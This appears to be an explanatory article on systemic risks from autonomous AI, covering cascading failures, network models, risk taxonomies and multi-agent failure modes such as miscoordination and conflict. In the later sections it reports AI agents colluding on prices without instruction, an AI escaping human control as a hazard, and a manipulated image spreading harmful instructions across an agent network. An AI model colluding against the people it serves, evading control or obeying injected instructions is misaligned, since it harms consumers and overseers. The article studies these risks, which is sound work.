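# Systemic risks from increasingly autonomous AI to society, the economy and the environment

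## What systemic risk means and how failures spread

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system will stop working, rather than just one of its parts. If one bank closes, its owners and some of its creditors lose money, but if the whole banking system stops working, shops cannot pay suppliers and employers cannot pay wages. Power grids, the internet, food supply and ecosystems can also fail in part or as a whole. Companies and governments now leave more of the decisions in such systems to artificial intelligence. AI programs trade securities, write and install software, order goods and run equipment, often with little human direction. Systemic risk from autonomous AI is the risk that the behavior of these programs, their faults, or their demand for electricity, water and chips will damage the systems that people depend on, suddenly or gradually.

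Most of the theory of systemic risk is older than autonomous AI. Economists developed it for banks, and physicists and engineers developed it for power grids and other networks.

### A term from banking

According to Ozgöde's *The Emergence of Systemic Financial Risk* (2011), the economist William Cline coined the term "systemic risk" during the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s, and a 1984 book carried it in its title. In a 1982 paper, Cline asked whether the global financial system would collapse if developing countries stopped servicing their debts. He had reason to worry, because in 1981 the nine largest American banks had lent these countries more than twice the banks' own capital. Earlier work had tried to predict which country would run into trouble, but Cline treated shocks as unpredictable and measured how large a shock the banks could survive. Later writers on risk make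 the same distinction, calling the event that does harm a "hazard" and the property that makes a system easy to harm "vulnerability".

Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, defined systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts", and many later authors start from this definition. Kaufman and Scott also found that bankers and economists used the term in three different ways. Some meant a single large shock that hits almost everyone at once. Others meant a chain of defaults, in which Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, and B then defaults on Bank C. The third meaning does not require the banks to be directly linked. When one bank fails, depositors look for others with similar investments and withdraw their money from all of them before anyone knows which are sound.

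Kaufman and Scott thought that one bank's failure very seldom sets off a chain of others. When Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest American bank, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had money in it. The government covered the losses, but congressional staff calculated that without this help only 27 other banks would have become insolvent, even if creditors had lost sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss. In the American record, trouble spread almost exclusively to banks with the same or similar exposures. This evidence predates the crisis of 2008, after which economists came to see the pattern of links between banks as far more important. It is still a reason not to assume that every link will spread a failure.

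The term has since spread to climate, pandemics and infrastructure. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) traces an accompanying shift in emphasis from the breakdown of the whole system to amplification, the process that makes the harm larger than the small disruption that began it. The term also became vaguer as its use widened. The Atlanta Fed's *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009) pointed out that an earthquake, a jump in the oil price and a coup would all fit one definition then in circulation. Naming the system and its function each time removes this vagueness. A power grid's function is to deliver electricity, so a blackout across a whole country is a systemic failure, unlike a local fault that cuts power to one street.

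### What makes an AI system autonomous

An AI agent, or autonomous AI, is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions without a person approving each one. Autonomy comes in degrees and is separate from ability. A mediocre model with a company's bank login may have much more autonomy than a brilliant model that only answers questions.

A firm that uses AI to buy supplies can give the system more autonomy in stages. At first, the system drafts each order and a manager signs it. The firm can then let it place small orders alone, then any order within a monthly budget, and eventually let it choose suppliers, bargain with their software and start other agents to help. At each stage, the system takes more steps between human checks, has a wider range of possible actions, and makes mistakes that are harder to undo. The system can also have a good deal of autonomy even when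 a manager formally approves every order, because a manager who signs 400 orders an hour is not really checking them.

### Dependence, coupling, feedback and resilience

A dependency network is a set of organizations, machines or services in which some need others in order to work. A café takes card payments through a terminal, the terminal needs a phone network, and the phone network needs electricity. The owner may never have heard of the company that processes the payments, which adds to the danger. *Social Physics* (2026), a manifesto for using physics methods to study society, says that in finance, incomplete knowledge of who has exposure to whom can severely impair any assessment of risk. If a power cut shuts down the phone network, and that stops the card payments, the result is a cascading failure, in which one failure causes others, which cause more in turn.

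Tight coupling is a connection between parts so direct and fast that there is little time or slack to stop a fault from spreading. Cars that follow one another at highway speed with two meters between them have it, so one driver's sudden braking can wreck twenty cars. With gaps of a hundred meters, the same braking costs everyone a few seconds. (The idea is central to normal accident theory, a sociological account of disasters in complex technology.)

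Feedback is an effect that acts back on its own cause. It can damp a change, as when a thermostat switches off the heating once the room warms. It can also amplify a change, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker turns a faint hum into a howl. Bank runs grow through amplification, since each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors a better reason to withdraw. Arnscheidt and colleagues caution against treating damping as good and amplification as bad, because damping can also hold a system in a state that everyone would like to leave.

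Resilience is a system's ability to absorb a shock, keep working and recover. A household with a week's food and a camping stove is more resilient to a storm, but the food costs money, takes up space and looks like waste in any week without one. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019) treats this as a general trade-off. An efficient system has many parts working together on one task, so it has fewer responses available when something unforeseen happens.

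### A cascade in five power lines

Suppose five power lines carry 100 units each into a city that uses 500. A tree brings down one line. The city still draws 500 units, so the other four must carry 125 each.

If each line has a capacity of 120, all four now exceed their limit. Protective switches disconnect them and the whole city loses power, although the tree hit a line that carried only a fifth of the supply. The four remaining lines had 20 units of spare capacity each, or 80 together, but they had to take on another 100.

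If each line has a capacity of 130, the four remaining lines have 120 units to spare between them, enough to absorb the failed line's load. Nobody in the city notices, but each line is now within 5 units of its limit. If a second line fails, the remaining three must carry about 167 each, and they fail too. To survive two failures, every line would need a capacity of about 167, and to survive three it would need 250. In general, when *k* out of *n* equal lines fail, each remaining line carries *n*/(*n* − *k*) times its original load, so protecting against each further failure requires a larger increase in each line's capacity than the one before.

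Spare capacity is one defense, and time to react is another. Three lines with a capacity of 130 each can carry 390 units, so an operator who quickly disconnects customers using the other 110, or 22 percent of demand, keeps the power on for everyone else. In the case with a capacity of 120, cutting just 4 percent of demand after the first failure would have kept the power on for the other 96 percent. Whether an operator can act in time depends on how long an overloaded line lasts before its switch opens.

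In a real grid, current divides according to the electrical properties of each path rather than in equal shares, and lines tolerate brief overloads. But each failure still adds load to the remaining lines, which makes the next failure more likely.

The five lines could also all shut down in the same second, with no load shifting from one to another, if they ran the same faulty control software. A capacity of 250 would not help in that case. This is a correlated failure, in which many parts fail at once because they share a cause. Such failures usually come from a monoculture, in which many users rely on the same or very similar models, data or suppliers.

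### What network theory adds

The five lines leave open whether more connection makes a system safer. For banks, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) proved in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* that this depends on the size of the shock.

A hypothetical example shows how their model works. Ten banks each expect 100 from their investments and must first pay 95 to depositors and other senior creditors, which leaves each with 5 to spare. Each bank also owes 100 to other banks and is owed 100 by them. Now suppose one bank's investments return 40 less than expected. After using its spare 5, it is 35 short on its debts to the other banks. If it owes money equally to all nine, each loses just under 4, and no other bank fails. If the banks instead form a ring, in which each owes its full 100 to the next, the neighbor takes the entire 35 loss, absorbs 5 and passes on 30. Six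 banks besides the first default before the loss is fully absorbed.

If the initial loss rises to 60, dense connection stops helping. The nine creditors now lose just over 6 each, more than the 5 they can spare, and all ten banks fail. The tipping point is 50, the total spare money in the system. In the paper's notation it is *n*(*a* − *v*), where *n* is the number of banks, *a* the normal return on a bank's investments and *v* what it owes to senior creditors. Below that point, the network in which every bank lends equally to every other is the safest and the ring is the worst. Above it, the two are equally bad, and a network of weakly linked clusters does better. If the ten banks had formed two separate groups of five, one group would have failed, with its depositors bearing much of the loss, and the other would have survived.

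The proof rests on strong assumptions. Every bank has the same total of claims and debts, the loans between banks are unsecured and fairly large, and in the basic version a single bank suffers the initial shock and can raise nothing by selling assets early. Losses spread only through contracts, so there is no panic. The result also depends heavily on default. In models where losses and gains pass along in simple proportion, the ring is as stable as any other arrangement in which all members have equal links. The result therefore applies best to other systems whose parts work normally until their reserve runs out and then stop, as power lines and many computer services roughly do.

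The other result concerns separate networks that depend on each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) starts from the blackout that hit much of Italy on September 28, 2003. Power stations there depended on a communication network for control, and the communication network depended on the power stations for electricity. In the paper's mathematical model, each node in network A depends on exactly one node in network B, and vice versa. Removing some A nodes at random disables their partners in B. B then breaks into fragments, and the nodes it loses disable more nodes in A. The failures spread back and forth until no more nodes fail.

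A single random network breaks down gradually under such damage. If its nodes have four links each on average, its largest connected cluster shrinks steadily and disappears only when about 75 percent of the nodes have gone. Two interdependent networks of the same kind collapse abruptly after the loss of about 39 percent, when the share of nodes working together as one cluster drops from about 31 percent to essentially zero. Sparser interdependent networks collapse after much less damage. The fraction of nodes that must survive the initial damage to prevent collapse is 2.4554 divided by the average number of links per node, so with 2.5 links per node the loss of 2 percent is enough to cause it. Highly connected hubs make a single network robust against random damage, but they are a weakness in interdependent networks because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

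*Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin, 2025) describes cascades at the critical point, where each failing node brings down an average of one more. If the average were lower, the cascade would die out.

The model of Buldyrev and colleagues also simplifies heavily. It wires each network at random and independently of the other, treats every dependence as mutual and total, and counts a node as working only if it belongs to the one giant cluster that spans both networks. The perfectly sharp step appears only in infinitely large networks. The model leaves out backup batteries, local control and the overloads of the five-line example. To map the Italian case, the researchers assigned each internet server to the nearest power station, which is a guess about which servers and stations depended on each other. In simulations that include the physics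 of power flow, closer links between a grid and its communications mostly made the grid less vulnerable, except where a communication failure immediately caused a grid failure. Abrupt collapse is therefore a real possibility for systems that cannot work at all without each other, but it should not be the default assumption for other systems.

### One hundred ladders

In a thought experiment by Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 100 ladders each have a one-in-ten chance of falling. If they stand apart, about ten will fall, and the chance that all of them fall is one in 10¹⁰⁰. If they are tied together, each ladder steadies its neighbors, so any given ladder is much less likely to fall. But if the structure does fall, all 100 ladders fall together, and the chance of that is no longer negligible.

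They put no number on that chance, but suppose it is one in a hundred. The average number of falls per trial then drops from ten to one, a large improvement. Yet an inspector who watched 50 trials would have a 60 percent chance of seeing no ladder fall, and might well certify the arrangement as safe. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam warn that connections can reduce the small, frequent failures from which people learn while raising the probability of the rare total one, and that standard statistics can then badly underestimate the extreme case. After a crash, people tend to blame the particular chain of events and guard against its repetition, but leave in place the connections that let the failure spread.

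### What autonomy can change

An AI agent that takes over work in such a network can change how fast faults spread, how large a single mistake can be, how similarly many users behave, and how often people check the work along the way.

The faster a failure spreads, the more of the protection has to be in place beforehand. The operator of the five lines could save most of the city only by acting before the switches opened. Kaufman and Scott argue that in banking, too, the faster losses spread, the harder it is to build a defense after the shock. Agents that respond to one another in seconds leave less time to act, but they can also use that time better than people do, since software can disconnect 4 percent of demand faster than an operator can make a phone call.

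Scale makes the shock larger. A purchasing clerk who misreads a contract spoils one order, but an agent that misreads it the same way across 10,000 accounts may cause a loss larger than the spare capacity of everyone around it. Beyond that point, in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, dense connections spread the damage instead of protecting against it.

Similarity may be the most troublesome of the four, because it can make firms fail together even when nothing connects them. If thousands of firms run agents built on one model, a single misleading input can cause the same error in all of them on the same day, and firewalls between the firms will not stop it. The banking record offers some support for this concern, since trouble there spread mainly among banks with similar exposures. How alike such agents are has to be measured, because firms that give the same model different data, instructions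 and limits may get quite different behavior from it.

The human checks are the hardest to value. People in a chain of transactions are slow and make errors, so removing them can make each step more reliable. But they also provide unplanned slack. When a clerk calls the supplier about an odd order, the call holds everything up for an hour, which gives a fault time to come to light. A firm loses almost nothing by dropping the signature of a manager who never read the orders, but it may lose much more by dropping the clerk. Its records will probably not show the difference, because nobody logs the orders that a phone call corrected.

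## The main categories of systemic risk from AI

Autonomous AI can make a failure worse through speed, scale, similarity between systems and the loss of human checks. Most published lists of systemic AI risks instead group them by what people could lose, such as jobs, fair elections or a stable climate. Researchers drew up these lists by different methods, and a risk that one group counts as systemic may appear under another heading elsewhere or not at all.

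### Thirteen categories and fifty sources

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists systemic risks from general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, like the ones behind chatbots. Later work builds on this list. The researchers searched three academic databases for English-language documents that paired a term for AI with a phrase such as "systemic risk", "societal harm" or "existential risk", and found 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three of them independently screened every title and abstract and settled disagreements by discussion. They then checked 112 documents more closely and kept 86. They skimmed these and noted the systemic risks each one discussed and the contributing causes it named.

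The result was 13 categories, in alphabetical order: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. A second list contains 50 sources of risk, including energy-intensive computing and terrorists' access to AI.

The 13 categories are of several kinds. Democracy, the economy and the environment are things that AI could damage. "Control", which covers AI that acts against human interests, is a cause of damage. "Governance" covers failures to prevent damage, and "irreversible change" describes a property any damage could have. One event can therefore fit several categories. If a government's AI agents wrongly cut off benefits to thousands of immigrants, and nobody could restore the old system, the event would come under discrimination, fundamental rights, governance and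 irreversible change.

The paper's 50 sources of risk are closer to the theory of how failures spread. They include reliance on the same algorithms, dependence on a few providers, high-speed operation and interconnected networks, any of which could contribute to the failure of a bank, a power grid or a hospital. But the paper does not link particular sources to particular risks.

Uuk and colleagues took their definition of systemic risk from the European Union's AI Act, where it means roughly large-scale harm to society. This covers more than the breakdown of a system, so their list includes harms to animals, which can be enormous even when every system keeps working. They also concluded that most of the harms build up gradually, like climate change, rather than happening suddenly. They call their work "purely descriptive" and take no position on whether any of the risks is plausible. They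 included risks that earlier documents had described, and many of those documents were not peer reviewed.

### Four levels, from one model to whole institutions

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) draws four criteria for systemic risk from definitions used in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The criteria are how large the harm is, whether it goes beyond the sum of the harms to individuals, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the system is so complex and interconnected that the effects spread unpredictably.

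They then distinguish four levels at which such harm can arise. At the first, a single model is so widely used that a bias in it affects hiring, lending and content moderation alike. At the second, several models fail together because they learned from similar data, as when trading models all sell at once. At the third, a model is combined with a large online platform. Their example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced large numbers of intimate images of people without their consent. At the fourth, AI becomes part of institutions such as the police, the courts or the financial system.

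Hacker and colleagues applied their criteria to discrimination, environmental damage and "hallucinations", the false statements that language models present as fact, and concluded that all three can be systemic. ChatGPT once falsely connected a Norwegian man with child murder, which seriously harmed him. The researchers would not call such errors systemic if they remained rare, but would once false statements became common enough to destroy trust in sources of information, including evidence in court. They set no threshold for this, so two careful readers could disagree about the same case.

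### Sudden and gradual harm

In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) first sort AI risks by cause. Two of the causes are misuse by people and misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that nobody intended. They call a risk "systemic" only when the harm comes from many AI systems interacting with one another and with society, even if every system works exactly as designed.

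The chapter divides these systemic risks by speed. In a "decisive" failure, an event pushes a connected system past a threshold, and it collapses before people can respond. "Accumulative" failures build up through many small changes. The chapter describes five: the erosion of shared knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment, the permanent entrenchment of present values, and "enfeeblement", the loss of human abilities through reliance on AI. It covers decisive failures much more briefly, partly because they overlap with its misuse scenarios.

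The division is useful because it indicates how much time there is to react, but it is not entirely clear-cut. As Grey and Segerie themselves note, the weakness behind a sudden failure builds up beforehand. For example, hospital staff may slowly forget how to schedule surgery without software, and nobody may notice for years, until the software fails.

### Where the lists differ

Uuk and colleagues classify the loss of human control over AI as a systemic risk, while Grey and Segerie classify it as a form of misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it under malfunctions, along with the unreliability of AI agents, and its systemic risks are effects on the labor market and on human autonomy. Uuk and colleagues also list environmental damage as a systemic risk, and it meets the criteria of Hacker and colleagues, but Grey and Segerie have no category for it among their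 systemic risks.

These differences come mostly from the purpose of each list. An election official needs to find anything that could damage elections, while an engineer needs to find risks by their cause. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, serves both needs. According to its *Repository Update* (2025), it holds over 1,700 risks from published frameworks and sorts them both by how, when and why they arise and by subject.

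Coverage of AI agents is thin. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a list for auditors, gives agents their own category but finds little equivalent in most other frameworks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) identifies a similar gap in European law, which does not require anyone to classify the risks of combined AI systems whose parts each comply with the rules but cause harm together. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores such risks through imagined scenarios in a power grid and a welfare system.

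### Five categories by mechanism

Whether a safeguard works depends on how the damage occurs. Buying from several AI suppliers, for example, helps against a fault in one of them but not against a shortage of electricity. Most of the risks on these lists fall into five categories by mechanism: correlated failure, harmful interaction between agents, overload of resources and infrastructure, dependence without a fallback, and erosion of institutions and human influence.

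| Category | Uuk and colleagues | Hacker and colleagues | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated failure | Sources: algorithmic monoculture, centralized platforms | Single model; several models | Sudden |
| Harmful interaction between agents | Sources: high-speed operation, interconnected networks, trading | Several models; model and platform | Sudden |
| Overload of resources and infrastructure | Category: environment. Source: energy-intensive processes | No level of its own, but environmental harm meets the criteria | No category of its own |
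| Dependence without a fallback | Sources: dependency on providers, automation bias, overreliance in critical sectors | Single model; model and institution | Gradual: enfeeblement |
| Erosion of institutions and human influence | Categories: democracy, economy, governance, information, power, irreversible change | Model and platform; model and institution | Gradual: lost knowledge, concentrated power, unemployment, entrenched values |

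The match is rough, and some risks do not fit. Warfare and security largely concern deliberate uses of AI. An attack is a hazard that can become systemic through one of the five mechanisms, for example by disabling a supplier that thousands of firms depend on. An AI system that escaped human control would also be a hazard, but it might do enormous harm without any of the five mechanisms.

### Correlated failure

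A good, cheap model attracts many users, who are then all exposed to the same hidden faults. Nobody notices this shared weakness until an unusual input, a bad update or an outage at the supplier affects all of them at once.

This happened on a small scale on January 13, 2026, at GitHub, a Microsoft service where programmers store and share code. According to the January *GitHub availability report* (2026), a configuration error occurred during an update to a model behind Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. For 46 minutes, an average of 18 percent of requests failed, and at the worst point all of them did. The error affected Copilot's chat features in several programs for writing code, so keeping a second program as a backup would not have helped if it also used Copilot. People could still write code by hand, so software development did not stop.

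Financial firms that share an AI supplier can face the same risk even if they use AI for different tasks, according to European Central Bank research reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

A person using an assistant such as a chatbot may catch a bad answer before it does harm, but an agent acts on it, and thousands of copies may act on it together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) argues that a bank that checks only its own agent misses the main danger, which is the collective behavior of all the agents that share a model. In the paper's mathematical analysis, separating the agents helps contain a fault that spreads from one to the next, but a minimum level of systemic risk remains unless someone prevents the fault or removes what the agents have in common.

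*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) goes further and treats correlated behavior as a new risk, on the mistaken ground that it is always intentional among humans. Depositors in a bank run, for example, act alike without having agreed to do so. Agents may, however, change how similar decisions are and how many happen at once.

### Harmful interaction between agents

Agents can also do harm together even when they have no fault in common. Suppose five trading agents hold the same share, priced at 100. Their owners have told them to sell if the price falls to 98, 96, 94, 92 and 90 respectively, and each sale lowers the price by 2. Bad news lowers the price to 98. The first agent sells, the price falls to 96, the second agent sells, and so on until all five have sold and the price is 88. Every agent followed its instructions, but the initial drop of 2 grew to 12. If each sale had lowered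 the price by only 1, the price would have stopped at 97 after the first sale, and the other four agents would not have sold.

A test of any one of these agents would have found nothing wrong, because the trouble comes from each agent responding to the previous one's action. It could have happened even if their owners had used five different models. The standard example is the "flash crash" of 2010. Grey and Segerie recount how trading programs reacted to one another and took a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. The crash is good evidence that interaction can do this kind of damage, but those programs were much simpler than current AI agents, so it is weak evidence of how often modern agents would do it.

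As agents become more autonomous, people have fewer chances to interrupt a chain of reactions between them. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that agents might move deposits out of a bank faster than the bank could respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Agents can also work out strategies their owners never specified, which makes their reactions harder to predict than five fixed selling prices. Interaction between agents can also combine with correlated failure. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the Bank of England had examined both agents that respond to similar information and agents that interact across firms. The two would be hard to tell apart in a real market.

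### Overload of resources and infrastructure

Even an agent that works perfectly uses computing power, electricity and other people's services. Overload begins when agents make an activity so easy that demand grows faster than anyone can add capacity. The affected service then slows down or fails for all its users, including those who don't use AI.

Repeated attempts can make an overload worse. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,100. The 100 that fail come back a second later, together with 1,100 new ones, and now 200 fail. If every failed request keeps returning, 2,000 arrive in the tenth second, twice what the service can handle, although the original demand was only 10 percent too high. A person who gets an error message may wait before trying again, but an agent may try again at once unless its developers have told it to wait.

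GitHub is again a useful case because programmers' agents create and change huge amounts of code there. The company began to expand its capacity tenfold in October 2025, and by February 2026 it had decided to prepare for thirty times its current scale, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*. On August 17, 2026, the service was down for more than three hours. Bishop (2026), in *GitHub outage disrupts developers worldwide in latest setback for Microsoft coding platform*, described the outage as the latest trouble at a platform whose planning had not kept up with AI coding tools. In its report for that month, GitHub (2026) described five incidents and "significant growth". Fast growth does not prove that overload caused any particular outage, since hurried rebuilding can also cause failures.

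Until recently, the number of programmers and their working hours limited the load, but one programmer can now leave twenty agents running overnight. The same problem arises with electricity, water and chips, more slowly and on a larger scale. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which draws on the list by Uuk and colleagues, classifies the resulting environmental risks.

### Dependence without a fallback

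When an agent takes over a task from a company's staff and does it well, the company may stop training people for the task, move the experienced staff elsewhere and let the old procedure lapse, because each step saves money. If the agent then fails or its supplier withdraws it, the company has no other way to do the job. If most companies in the industry have done the same, they cannot lend each other staff either. The textbook chapter *Systemic Risks* points out that competition pushes companies in this direction, since a firm that does not automate may lose out to those that do.

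The second part of the January failure at GitHub shows a mild form of this. After the company's engineers had undone their own error, full recovery took another 35 minutes because OpenAI was having trouble with one of the models it supplied to Copilot, and GitHub could only wait. When a different model degraded on November 25, 2026, users could switch instead of waiting. The company advised them to pick another model or let Copilot choose, according to outages.live's *GitHub* (2026), a page that tracks service failures.

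Human skills, once lost, are harder to replace than an AI model. Grey and Segerie compare AI's effect on human skills with satellite navigation's effect on people's sense of direction. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) sorts the risks of workplace agents into 15 categories and covers how people work with agents as well as technical faults. Autonomy matters because a clerk who corrects an assistant's drafts still sees every case and stays in practice, while one who supervises an agent may see only the few cases it cannot handle, which are likely to be the hardest.

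### Erosion of institutions and human influence

An institution can keep running while it gets worse at its job. Hacker and colleagues give the example of predictive policing, in which software uses past records to decide where to send patrols. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have spent more time in the northern one and recorded 60 crimes there against 40 in the southern one. The software sends 60 percent of patrols north. Officers find more crime where they patrol more, so next year's records again show 60 and 40. The forecast appears correct, and the department keeps sending out patrols but no longer learns where crime happens.

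Similar loops could affect lending, hiring or the news. The larger worry is that people could lose influence if many institutions work this way. Workers can refuse an order, officials can make an exception, and voters can remove a government, but these powers depend on institutions needing people and responding to them. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of this influence as AI replaces human participation.

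Software that recommends patrols still needs a sergeant to send them, and the sergeant may object because he or she knows that the southern district has a problem. If an agent assigns the patrols itself, the sergeant no longer has that chance to object, and the department loses one of its few ways to discover its mistake. No single decision of this kind does much damage, so none may ever prompt anyone to raise concerns.

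### What the lists cannot establish

A literature review shows what researchers have written about. Much of that writing repeats earlier work, and the 1,700 entries in the MIT repository fall into 24 kinds of risk. Criteria and scenarios depend on the judgment of the people who devise them. None of these lists includes estimates of how likely its risks are, and the 13 categories are listed alphabetically rather than ranked.

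For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT repository. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and the experts could revise their answers after seeing those of the others. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks, if organizations and governments took no further measures. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

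These figures are the experts' beliefs, as Saeri and colleagues say. Some of the experts had volunteered, and each gave probabilities only for risks in their own field, so they may have been more worried than most. Losses could also reach the threshold without a system failing. For example, millions of separate frauds could add up to $100 billion while every bank stayed open.

The severity scale may also be poorly suited to measuring slow harm. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of the 24 risks when all the experts could name their three greatest concerns, but twentieth by expected severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have worried about things the scale does not fully capture, and warn that its thresholds are easier to imagine for an attack than for a gradual change in society.

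## The view that interacting AI agents will cause sudden breakdowns

Some researchers expect AI agents to cause sudden breakdowns even if every agent works as its developers intended. They think the danger comes from how agents respond to one another, and that a failure can spread from agent to agent before people can step in. A sociologist made a similar argument about nuclear power plants forty years ago.

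### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in 1984, partly to explain the 1979 disaster at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pumps that fed the cooling system stopped, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and a control-room light wrongly indicated that the valve had closed. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The plant could probably have withstood any one of these faults alone.

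Perrow argued that such accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. By complexity he meant that the parts interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means that there is little time to respond once something fails. A university is complex, but its staff have time to fix a mistake such as a double-booked room. A dam leaves little time once it starts to fail, but engineers can work out most of the ways that could happen. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, not because they happen often. Extra safety equipment may not prevent them, since it adds more parts that can interact.

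AI agents add complexity. A conventional program accepts only the kinds of input its programmers planned for, but an agent can act on any email or web page and deal with agents from companies its developers have never heard of. Nobody can list all the possible interactions beforehand.

Whether agents are tightly coupled depends on how people use them. An agent that pays each invoice on arrival passes on a mistake at once, while one that holds payments overnight gives the accounts department a chance to catch it. Agents can also loosen the coupling. If a supplier fails, an agent may find another within seconds, whereas a reactor has no substitute for cooling water. But holding payments overnight costs money. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) expects autonomous agents to have a competitive advantage over systems that keep people involved, which gives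 firms a reason to remove the delays that would contain a fault.

Normal accident theory does not include an estimate of how often accidents will happen, so forty years without one at a plant would not refute it. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations, such as air traffic control, also dispute that the accidents are unavoidable. Perrow's accidents begin with parts that fail, but some of the failures that worry AI researchers can happen without a faulty part. Darius and colleagues cite the computer scientist John Rushby, who found two ways for safe parts to form an unsafe whole. The parts may interact where nobody expected them to, or they may behave unexpectedly along a known connection.

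### Three ways for agents to fail together

The report by Hammond and more than forty other researchers is the fullest account of how interacting AI agents could cause sudden breakdowns. It distinguishes three kinds of failure, based on the agents' goals and what people want from the agents.

In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which they described as requiring drivers to pull over to the left. When the two models shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The researchers chose rules that clash, so the high failure rate is unsurprising. But each model followed the rule it had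 learned, so testing either one alone could have missed the problem.

Conflict occurs when agents with different goals end up with a result that is worse for some of them, and better for none, than another they could have reached. The report describes a 2024 experiment by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of agents shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The experiment tested 15 language models, and even with the best one, the agents used up the shared resource in nearly half of all cases. When one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more.

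Agents collude when they cooperate where people want them to compete. After German filling stations began to adopt pricing software in 2017, profit margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors and by 9 percent across all markets with competition. This suggests that the programs had adapted to one another's prices, although nobody had told them to cooperate.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI improves, because more capable agents will communicate better. But conflict and collusion could get worse, since more capable agents may also be better at pursuing their owners' interests at other people's expense.

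The report also describes seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of the three failures.

| Risk factor | How it does harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another needs but cannot check | A seller's agent cannot prove that a used car is sound, so the buyer's agent refuses a good deal |
| Network effects | Small changes in the agents or their links alter the behavior of the whole group | A model rewrote 100 news articles again and again, and the share of factual questions it could answer from them fell from 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth version |
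| Selection pressures | Training or competition favors harmful behavior | In a game where later agents inherited successful strategies, Claude models kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, while Gemini models often fell below 60 percent |
| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents keep adapting to one another | Two pricing programs on Amazon pushed a biology textbook to $24 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make promises that nobody can cancel | The Soviet Union built a system to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders could no longer order one |
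| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting molecules and making chemicals could together design dangerous compounds |
| Multi-agent security | Links between agents give attackers new routes | In a network of up to a million agents, a single manipulated image could spread harmful instructions to all of them |

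The textbook shows how quickly rules that are harmless alone can cause problems together. Suppose one program always charges 99 percent of its rival's price, and the rival always charges 130 percent of the first program's price. Either rule makes sense against a competitor with a fixed price, but together they raise prices by almost 29 percent a round, so a $100 book costs more than $1 million after 37 rounds. The owners have 37 days to notice if the programs update once a day, but only 37 seconds if they update every second.

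A person on duty may not help much at that speed. Hammond and colleagues cite an automated American missile defense system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The system's operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted it.

Only part of the report by Hammond and colleagues supports the prediction of *sudden* breakdowns. For example, higher fuel prices cost drivers money for years without stopping the sale of fuel. Emergent agency remains speculative and is the only one of the seven factors for which they give no case study. Several of their experiments also used GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current models. The best support comes from network effects and destabilizing dynamics, because both can turn a small disturbance into a large one without any further mistake.

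### From household batteries to a blackout

The most detailed account of such a breakdown is the power-grid scenario by Darius and colleagues. They imagine a grid with AI agents at every level. In each home, agents control the heating, washing machine, solar panels and battery to keep the bill low. An aggregator combines many homes into a "virtual power plant", which sells their spare electricity and their flexibility as if it were one large supplier. Other agents help grid operators forecast demand, relieve overloaded lines and share out reserves, and others trade electricity across borders.

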